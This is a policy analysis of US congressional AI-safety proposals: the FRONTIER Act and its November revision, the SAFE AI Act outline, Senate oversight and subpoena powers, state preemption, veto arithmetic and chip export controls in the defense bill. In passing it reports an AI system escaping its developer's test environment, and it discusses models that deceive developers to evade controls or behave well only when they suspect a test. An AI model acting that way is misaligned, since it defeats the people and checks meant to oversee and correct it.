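Democrats can start investigating before they choose among the designs. The law firm K&L Gates expects more inquiries under Democratic control and thinks committee leaders will affect the risk to private companies (*Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, 2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is an ongoing collection of lawmakers' statements about what they will pursue. In late November, most of these statements concerned Nvidia's compliance with export controls, including Warren's demand for answers from the company and Andy Kim's call for two cabinet secretaries to testify under oath.

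In August Warner and four Democratic colleagues also pressed the administration to explain its standards for judging whether a model threatens national security, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Van Hollen has led calls for the Federal Aviation Administration to be more transparent about an AI tool for managing air traffic, and wants the agency to pause the tool until it has been tested further. From January the senators' committees will be able to back such requests with subpoenas.

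From an AI company, a committee could demand:

- test results and incident logs, including those for models the company never released
- the outside auditors' reports that companies promised their boards in September's White House accord
- messages in which staff warned managers about a danger
- correspondence with CAISI and the White House, which might reveal how the unpublished testing framework works
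- sworn testimony from executives and engineers.

A committee's subpoena must relate to something Congress could legislate on, which is easy to show while senators are drafting AI bills. A company cannot refuse because a document contains trade secrets, although committees often agree to keep them confidential. Companies, unlike individual witnesses, also have no right to refuse on the grounds of self-incrimination. Classified material needs separate handling. A committee could try to subpoena a model's weights, but it would have no good way to test them and would create another copy for spies to steal.

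Committees differ in who may issue a subpoena. According to the Future of Life Institute, Cruz was seeking the power in 2025 to issue subpoenas alone as chair of Commerce, as the chair of Homeland Security can. That power might now be useful to Cantwell, who would otherwise need the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote, which Democrats could normally win.

If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the Senate can vote to sue it in federal court. It can also refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to bring criminal charges that carry up to a year in prison. The statute that lets the Senate sue generally does not cover federal officials acting in their official capacity. Democrats may therefore find it easier to get CAISI's test results from OpenAI than from the Commerce Department.

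A Senate inquiry into Backpage, a classified-advertising website that sex traffickers used, shows how long a fight can take:

1. In October 2015 a subcommittee of Homeland Security subpoenaed the company's chief executive, who refused to comply fully.
2. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to sue him.
3. In August a judge ordered him to hand over the documents.
4. In January 2017 the subcommittee published its report, which found that the company had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime.
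5. In April 2018 a law making it easier to sue and prosecute such websites took effect.

The investigation gave Congress evidence the company would never have volunteered. A different committee, Commerce, approved the Senate's bill. But getting the documents took about ten months, even though the Senate backed the demand unanimously. An AI company with good lawyers could delay a less popular subpoena past Schumer's six-month deadline for drafting the rules. Most companies negotiate instead, because a public fight with Congress can alarm customers and investors.

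### Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

Senators who obtain thousands of pages of test results will need people who can understand them. Van Hollen wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. It worked for committees of both chambers. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it.

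The office could not regulate anyone. Its staff and outside experts examined the evidence and set out Congress's options, usually without recommending one. It produced about 750 reports and other studies. In 1983 it found little scientific evidence that lie detectors could screen employees reliably, and five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. In 1993 it estimated that an aircraft spraying 100 kilograms of anthrax over Washington could kill between 130,000 and three million people. A similar study of AI might estimate how much a frontier model would help someone carry out such an attack.

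Republicans defunded the office in 1995 as part of a campaign to shrink government. The office cost about $22 million a year, a little more than twice CAISI's budget today. Supporters of the cut said that universities and other congressional agencies could provide the same advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has since built a technology team, and Congress could expand that team instead.

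Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Reopening it would mainly require money and new appointments to its board, so Democrats could put it in the annual bill that funds Congress. The president would have to sign that bill, but would be much less likely to veto it over a small research office than over mandatory testing. Speed would be a bigger problem, because the old office often took more than a year over a major report, and AI companies now release several generations of models in that time. A revived office would need to answer committees' urgent questions within weeks while keeping enough specialists for longer studies.

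## The House proposals and how they differ from the Senate's

The House and Senate must pass the same text before an AI bill can become law, and House members have their own proposals. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed one, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Trahan revised it on 19 November, and three other members released an outline of a separate bill the same day. The House proposals rely more on private evaluators than the main Senate testing bills do. Both chambers are divided over state laws.

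### The June discussion draft

Members of Congress often circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, covered far more than frontier safety, with sections on AI in schools, job losses, fraud, free speech, cybersecurity and research.

The draft's safety provisions combined private audits of frontier developers with a larger CAISI. The secretary of commerce would have had 60 days to establish the center in law, and the center would have tested American and foreign systems. Its standards would have stayed voluntary, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The office's question-and-answer document (2026) put CAISI's new budget at $100 million a year, up from $15 million, though the Associated Press later reported a current budget of $10 million. The center could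 also have paid technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

In return, states would have lost much of their power over AI developers for three years, Roll Call reported. The draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model but allowed laws on how people use or deploy one. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to ArcaMax, it would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another law on watermarks. States would therefore have given up more than their frontier rules, since neither of those provisions has much to do with catastrophes.

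The three-year limit was a real concession because the ceiling's supporters would need the votes to renew it, rather than leaving its critics to find the votes to change a permanent one. Supporters would also have to defend how the federal rules had worked. Developers, however, would get only a short period of uniform rules and might have to prepare for the state laws to return.

Few safety advocates liked the draft. One group told Roll Call that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, opposed its treatment of state laws.

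### Which companies the FRONTIER Act would cover

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It leaves out schools, jobs and most of the draft's other subjects. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

The *FRONTIER Act* sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the one below it:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to. This is the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, but here the count includes later fine-tuning.
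- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the same period.

The June draft exempted any company with revenue of $50 million or less in the previous year, however powerful its model. The July bill removed that exemption from the lowest tier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentioned Safe Superintelligence, which it described as worth $32 billion. The July bill would cover such a company if it trained a model above the threshold, even without any sales.

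A laboratory that spent $6 billion on research and earned $40 million would still escape most of the duties, because the upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending. It would be an ordinary frontier developer and would need no safety framework or audit. Yet the senators who talk about self-improving AI are worried about exactly this kind of company, one that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one. Requiring either high revenue or high spending would close the gap, but it would also bring in companies with large revenues and modest AI budgets.

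Another weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. The bill directs officials to consider better training methods when they review the threshold, but such methods are a reason to lower it.

### Reports, audits and licensed verifiers

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model by its release date. It would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the June draft allowed 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. These deadlines match New York's and are much shorter than the 30 days in Warner and Schatz's September bill.

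Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Only the second requires harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a loss of control because the bill, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, does not exempt tests from that category. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week. She said such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors", according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

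The July bill, however, dropped the June draft's requirement to report any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". If a company's filter against bioweapons advice stopped working for a weekend and only an engineer noticed, the company would have had to report it under the June draft, but probably not under the July bill.

Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had. They would also have to send the department a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They would have to register with the department, and private companies would have to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of them. Fines for breaking the transparency and reporting rules could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

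An auditor who checks compliance can give a perfect score to a company with a bad plan. For the very large developers, the bill therefore adds an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses and that judges whether the company's precautions are adequate. It would have access to records, staff and systems, and its work would cover internal models as well as released ones. It would report at least every six months, on this timetable:

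1. The verifier sends its report to the department and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about any recommended fixes.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the department a summary with that opinion and publishes a redacted version of the report.

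The bill requires no waiting period before a release. If a developer received a report on 15 October, finished training a new model on 1 November and released it on 1 March, the next regular report would not be due until 15 April. The verifier is supposed to watch continuously, and it must send a supplementary report within seven days of finding that its earlier assessment no longer holds, but the timing of that report depends on how quickly it examines the new model. Under Warner and Schatz's bill, the government would have access from 15 January regardless of what the verifier was doing.

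The system would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, Commerce would have until 28 December to write the licensing rules. Large developers would need their frameworks and first audits under way by July 2028. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed, so if that happened in March 2028, some might not hire one until March 2029.

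These deadlines depend on a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and review the incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The bill charges fees to cover the cost of registration but gives the office no general budget. The $100 million for CAISI was dropped along with the rest of the June draft.

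### Benefits against catastrophe

The July bill's standard for "adequate" is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) confirms that this is the benchmark for verifiers' assessments.

It can lead to strange results. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a one in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is:

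0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

The benefits are twice as large, so the model passes. If a $50 million safeguard halved the chance of disaster, it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, a hundred times its cost. A company that refused to buy it would have trouble defending itself under the duty of care in the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft, but the model would pass the July benchmark with or without the safeguard.

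The benchmark is stricter than a duty of care when a model has few benefits, because the remaining risk may be too high even if the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. A law could use both tests. Either way, the verifiers would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The developer also knows most about the benefits and has an incentive to exaggerate them. Those benefits go largely to the company and its customers, while a disaster could hurt anyone.

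### Emergency orders

In July, the FRONTIER Act already included a power for the secretary of commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

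"Imminent" is weaker than it sounds, because the bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The secretary would apparently have to show that the risk exists now, but the disaster itself could be months away. The damage threshold is harder to meet because the bill counts only a single incident. In the earlier hospital example, one attack that shut down 60 hospitals at once would cost $1.2 billion and qualify, but 60 separate attacks with the same total cost probably would not.

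Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March 2027. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide, so the decision could come as late as 10 April. The secretary could then issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could go to court only after the final order, unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The model could stay off during the case.

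A provisional order expires within 45 days. If the secretary never issued a final one, a company could lose its main product until 15 April without a judge examining the reasons. Cruz, who wanted "independent judges" involved, would have reason to object. Supporters could answer that the secretary must normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first, must tell Congress within three days of issuing an order, and must bear the burden of proof at the hearing. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

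The section would also provide the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other order based on that risk. These limits address the Commerce Department's sudden June order against Anthropic better than Warner's July bill does. Officials could still try to avoid them by citing a different reason, such as export control, though the bill covers actions based even "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk.

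### What the July bill would leave to the states

The July bill narrowed the June draft's restrictions on states but dropped the three-year limit. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of how they handle catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their rules on child safety, government purchasing and the use of AI. They would also keep their general laws, so the hospital in the earlier example could probably still sue for negligence.

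That was enough for Public Knowledge to switch from opposing the plan to supporting it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the override of state safeguards and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill dropped that protection.

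The wording could block state rules that have no federal equivalent while leaving more burdensome ones in place. The clause on incident reports covers safety incidents involving "an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic. A court could read it to stop New York from making a developer report that an outsider had used its model to attack a single hospital, even though the federal rule would not require that report either. The three areas do not include binding rules about how a model must behave, so California might lose its disclosure law but keep the mandatory standards that Newsom's office is working on, which developers would find much more burdensome. Developers' lawyers would argue that Congress could not have meant this.

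State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies that broke the reporting and audit rules. This partly addresses the concern that a hostile administration would not enforce the federal law. But if the US attorney general filed a case over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop while the federal one continued. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could therefore file first and settle for a small penalty.

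### Trahan's revisions of 19 November

Trahan published a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision keeps the name of the July bill but changes its terms for the states and gives the government more control over evaluations.

The largest change is that federal rules would become a floor that states could exceed, as ARI and its allies had asked of the Senate in September. This removes much of the bill's appeal for companies. Under the July version, they would have accepted audits and emergency orders in exchange for a single set of reporting rules. The revision would give them stronger federal duties and leave the state duties in place.

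The government would also assign evaluators to companies and guarantee those evaluators access. In the July bill, a very large developer chooses and hires its own verifier from the licensed ones, so a verifier that wants its contract renewed has a reason to go easy on the developer. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they expected a bad rating. The July bill has some protections against this, including conflict-of-interest rules and an annual Government Accountability Office report on whether the verifiers are independent. Assignment goes further by removing the company's choice. However, an administration that dislikes regulation could assign the least demanding evaluators.

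Corrective orders, backed by penalties and courts, fill a gap between recommendations and emergency orders. If a verifier found the weak filter in the hospital example and recommended a better one, the July bill would require the developer to respond in writing and publish a version of the findings. But the bill sets no fine for declining the recommendation, unless the developer had also broken its own safety framework or a Commerce rule. The secretary could not use an emergency order either if the likely damage was below $1 billion and the number of victims below the limit. With a corrective order, the government could require the better filter while the model stayed in use. That seems a more useful power than a shutdown, since most safety problems will be fixable and far short of a catastrophe.

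The revision would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which should settle the complaint that the July bill gave one official a large job with hardly any office. The new office would still need money and staff, which Congress normally provides in a separate spending bill.

Companies would also have to report near misses, meaning failures that could have caused serious harm but did not. Airlines have learned much from such reports, because near misses are more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The change moves back toward the June draft, which would have covered a failed filter. If near misses are defined too broadly, the new office could receive more reports than it can handle, since a model that millions of people use will produce minor failures every hour.

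Trahan also lists reports of models that deceive their developers. The July bill already required some of these reports, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. A broader reporting duty would give the government earlier warning. It would matter most for models that behave well when they suspect a test, because a developer may discover their deception only by accident.

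There is no public sign that Obernolte supports these changes. His office's July release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), promoted a "national, risk-based framework", whereas a floor would leave developers with state frameworks as well. That is a reason to expect resistance, not proof that he has refused. He could also accept the corrective orders and reject the floor. Until he or another Republican endorses the revision, it is safer to treat it as Trahan's own proposal and the July bill as the bipartisan one.

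### The SAFE AI Act outline

Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released their outline on the same day as Trahan's summary. The title of the announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the planned legislation as "sweeping". An outline has no legal force even within the House, because a committee cannot approve or amend it as a bill.

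The SAFE AI Act would give the government an emergency power to stop a dangerous model, similar to section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act's drafters will need to decide how much danger justifies an order, whether an order can cover a model used only inside the company, how long it lasts and when a judge may review it. They could borrow section 8's answers to these questions.

To use an emergency power, officials also need to know about the emergency. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Without a similar source of warnings, officials might learn about the danger from news reports.

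The two House efforts are not necessarily rivals. Trahan and Beyer had jointly led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders two months earlier (the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). Unlike Trahan's revision, the SAFE AI Act has a public Republican backer, Maloy.

### The five proposals compared

The table covers the two Senate efforts that came closest to general safety legislation and the three House proposals.

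| | Warner–Schatz bill, September | Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department | No bill text yet |
| Trigger | A frontier developer plans a release | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger companies | Frontier AI; exact thresholds await bill text | A dangerous model, for the emergency power |
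| Evaluator | Government board | Government auditors; senators disagreed about who would run the tests | Private auditors and licensed verifiers, which developers hire | Evaluators the government assigns, with guaranteed access | No bill text yet |
| Incident reports | 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent national security threat | None in Reuters' accounts | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement for an imminent risk to life | Adds near misses and deception of developers | No bill text yet |
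| Power to stop or correct | Binding standards; Roll Call reported no power to stop a release | Block an unsafe model, with a court challenge | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Corrective orders backed by penalties and courts | Emergency power to stop a model |
| State laws | Apparently no ceiling | Ceiling on some of the same risks | Ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Floor | No bill text yet |
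| Status | Cruz blocked it on 29 September | Unpublished; talks stalled | Introduced; no House vote | Summary published; bill text to follow | Outline published |

### Whether the chambers are split

Trahan's revision in the House and Warner and Schatz's bill in the Senate would protect state laws, while the July FRONTIER Act in the House and the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft in the Senate would override them. Neither chamber has adopted any of these proposals, so none of them shows the position of either chamber as a whole. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in the two chambers to regulate AI or help the industry grow.

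Democrats disagree over how far federal law should limit state AI laws. Klobuchar negotiated a draft with a ceiling, while Markey has fought federal limits on state AI laws. Trahan supported a broad three-year ceiling in June, a narrower permanent one in July and a floor in November. Her position changed more in those five months than most Senate Democrats' positions differ from one another. Sanders and Casar wrote their superintelligence ban together and introduced it in both chambers.

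Republicans are also divided. Hawley wants mandatory testing, and Cruz objects to giving one board so much power. In the House, Speaker Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, but Obernolte, Maloy and Nathaniel Moran of Texas have each backed proposals for binding rules. Obernolte's bill would let a cabinet secretary shut down a company's research, which goes further than Warner's July bill.

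One difference roughly follows chamber lines. The main Senate testing bills rely on government testers, while the FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors and verifiers under government supervision. But Senators Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both want outside evaluators, and the June House draft would have made CAISI several times larger. Trahan's plan to have the government assign the evaluators falls between the two approaches.

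### Differences of substance and of readiness

The hardest difference to settle is whether federal rules should be a floor or a ceiling for state rules, because a state either can or can't add its own audit rule. Negotiators could compromise by limiting a ceiling to a few subjects, as the July proposal did, or to three years, as the June proposal did.

The timing of the government's access to a model matters almost as much. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would follow models throughout development, including those that a 45-day access rule would miss because the company never released them. But the bill doesn't require companies to delay a release until the verifiers have finished. Congress could require both verification and 45-day access, but companies would complain, with some justification, unless the government accepted the verifiers' results on subjects they had already covered.

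The proposals also differ on how serious a problem must be before officials can issue an order. The July FRONTIER Act requires a risk of catastrophe. Trahan's corrective orders and the enforceable standards in Warner and Schatz's bill could address smaller defects. The Senate draft's duty of care would fall in between, depending on what "reasonable" and "catastrophic" mean in the draft.

Other differences are smaller than they look. Four of the five proposals put the Commerce Department in charge, so negotiators should quickly settle whether to call its new body a board or an office. Incident deadlines are also easy to bargain over, because negotiators can choose a figure between 72 hours and 30 days.

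Much of the remaining difference reflects how complete each draft is. The July FRONTIER Act runs to 74 pages and specifies how many days a company has to request a hearing. The SAFE AI Act is an outline, and nobody outside the Senate talks can check the wording of the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft. An empty cell in the table may therefore reflect a disagreement or a question the drafters haven't reached yet. A more detailed bill isn't necessarily better law. For example, the FRONTIER Act numbers its definitions but elsewhere cites them by letter, including a "subsection (l)" that does not exist, though committee staff could fix this quickly.

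No House committee appears to have marked up the FRONTIER Act. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wanted a markup in September and new language on containment, meaning how developers keep a model inside its test environment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported his plan in August, after the Hugging Face attack. The bill will lapse on 3 January with the others. Trahan will then be in the majority and can introduce her revision without Obernolte, but House Democrats would have to choose between her floor and the Republican cosponsors who signed on to the ceiling.

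## What could become law under President Trump

An AI bill that passes both chambers becomes law only if Trump accepts it or Congress overrides his veto. Senate Democrats could therefore pass an ambitious bill in 2027 that never takes effect. Such a bill would put Republicans on record and give a Democratic president something to sign in 2029, but companies could keep releasing models without government testing until then.

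### The votes

The table assumes that every member votes and that all 56 Democrats support the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Pass the bill in the Senate | 51 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 290 minus the number of Democrats |

The new Senate will have 44 Republicans, so overriding a veto would take votes from a quarter of them. In the House, if one party held 240 seats, it would need 50 votes from the other.

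Democrats would need more Republican votes if they split. A federal ceiling on state laws would attract Republicans, but it could drive away Markey and the ten cosponsors of his bill on states' rights. If all eleven voted no, the other 45 Democrats would need 15 Republicans just to end debate.

Absences would make it easier to override a veto, but not to end debate. If six Republicans stayed away, an override would take 63 of 94 votes, and Democrats would need only seven Republicans. A senator who wanted the law but feared Trump could help by missing the override vote.

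### Republicans who have backed binding rules

Hawley is the best-known Republican supporter of mandatory rules, but John Kennedy has also proposed one. His AI Emergency Button Act, which the Senate blocked in September, would have required developers to install a way for people to shut their systems down, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

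| Republican | Rules backed | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Josh Hawley, Missouri | Government testing before deployment; product liability | Few Republican partners |
| Sen. John Kennedy, Louisiana | Shutdown ability | Has backed only a narrow bill |
| Sen. Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee | Federal safety evaluations; product liability | Entered the 2026 race for governor, so may leave the Senate |
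| Sens. Ted Cruz, Texas, and John Thune, South Dakota | Duty of care and a power to block models, in unfinished talks | Draft limits state laws |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte, California | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Bill limits state laws |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran, Texas | Shutdown ability and orders to use it | Covers only large companies that sell access to their models |
| Rep. Celeste Maloy, Utah | Emergency power to stop a dangerous model | Outline only |

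Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, has also sponsored a House bill with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for tracking AI agents and revoking their access. The institute's standards are normally voluntary, so the bill is weaker evidence of support for binding rules.

The table lists five Republican senators, one more than Democrats need to end debate, but the five have not backed the same bill. A testing bill that left state laws alone could probably get Hawley's vote and perhaps Kennedy's. A bill with a ceiling might win over Cruz and Thune, and Thune could bring colleagues with him. Four Republican votes for some AI safety bill therefore look attainable, but nobody has publicly identified eleven Republicans who would defy Trump over one.

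### Trump's position since the election

Trump rejected new rules in a September post, saying the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* said the post dampened the momentum for legislation. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, Roll Call reported. He has a point, since his administration used an existing power to shut off two Anthropic models in June, but that power protects the public only when a president chooses to use it.

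Before the election, Trump also promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. On 6 November, three days after they lost it, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, according to Claims Journal. He has not announced any change in his position on mandatory rules since then.

Trump does not reject every bill with Democratic support. On 3 December he signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, as the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) announced. But Republicans still controlled the Congress that passed it, so it doesn't show how he will treat bills from a Democratic Congress.

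A bill can also become law without the president's signature if he neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. A bipartisan housing bill became law this way in July, according to CBS News' *Bipartisan housing bill automatically becomes law after Trump refuses to sign it*. Trump had withheld his signature to pressure Congress to pass the SAVE America Act, an elections bill. He opposes AI mandates themselves, however, so a veto of an AI bill is more likely.

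### What he might want in return

The administration's clearest demand is a single national standard to replace state AI laws, so Trump could claim a bill limiting those laws as a victory.

Trump would probably also want light duties for companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the veto threat is useful because it could steer Congress toward light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. This is a plausible forecast of what Trump would sign, but it doesn't establish that such rules would be strong enough.

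The September accord between Trump and the AI companies is an obvious starting point for a law, which could require the accord's outside audits and add a duty to report serious incidents. Trump has praised the accord, so he would have trouble calling such a law a hoax. Democrats would have to decide whether it was worth accepting a limit on how strict state laws can be. If the audits stayed as private as they are under the accord, the public would lose California's disclosure rules in that trade and get very little in return.

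### A standalone bill

A bill that deals only with AI gives senators the most time to examine the details. With a Democratic leader scheduling the votes, a single objection like the one that stopped Warner's bill would no longer be enough to block an AI-only bill.

Supporters also point to public opinion. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Giella that 81 percent of voters in the group's pre-election polling wanted candidates who support AI safety. But few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety, and the result gives little indication of whether voters would accept slower releases or a federal ceiling.

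Trump could veto even a popular bill that gets floor time, so a narrow bill has the best chance of becoming law. Congress could establish CAISI in law or require incident reports. Either measure would leave companies free to release their models and give Trump less to object to. Democrats could also pass a broader bill to show what they would do under a different president.

### Chip export controls and the defense bill

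Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill Trump needs. Congress is now trying this with export controls on AI chips in the annual defense bill (NDAA). The controls restrict foreign buyers and don't govern how American developers build or test models, so this attempt is a better test of the method than of support for safety rules.

An earlier attempt failed in 2025. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted his Gain AI Act in that year's defense bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing and negotiators took it out, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three measures into the next defense bill, and Beijing denounced them, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. Faisal described what the measures would do after months of negotiation:

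- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and their equivalents to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centers. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
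- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.

If Trump signed the bill on 18 December 2026 and both periods began that day, the allies would have until 17 May 2027. The chip ban would last until at least 18 June 2028, seven months before Trump's term ends, so his administration might still influence what happened after the ban.

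Mills (2026) reported in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that Nvidia and its rival AMD had lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, called for a defense bill without them and argued that Congress should protect American technology without harming the chip industry. A more general objection to putting AI rules in a defense bill is that a senator who dislikes one clause can reject it only by voting against the whole bill, so a badly drafted rule could become law with little scrutiny.

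### The Nvidia dispute

The chip measures gained support in November because of a dispute over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November after an affair with a suspected Chinese spy raised national security concerns, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Its board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", and NBC News reported that Trump had pushed the board to act, according to Hendrix and Jackson's collection.

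Schumer promised to investigate any wrongdoing. Some Republicans also objected, including John Curtis of Utah, who publicly asked which people in the government had weighed in and what they had told the board. The dispute made it harder for the White House to present Nvidia's objections as a neutral view of the national interest.

On 3 December, Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, signaled support for the measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted Politico calling this a "significant endorsement". Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill.

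At a hearing of Scott's committee that day, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Scott had approved the measures shortly before the hearing began, so he cannot have been responding to that admission. The previous weeks of controversy may have influenced him, but the measures already had powerful backers in both parties.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee. Leaders have since agreed to include the chip measures in the final text, so it matters less which version contained them. That text was still unpublished on 4 December, though Bloomberg expected it within days. Both chambers must then pass it.

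Trump would probably sign a defense bill that contained AI rules, though he could veto it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that Trump will have to sign "almost anything" in the bill because he wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war. But Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over their users' posts. Congress overrode the veto within nine days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Republicans who would not defy Trump over an AI bill might do so over a defense bill.

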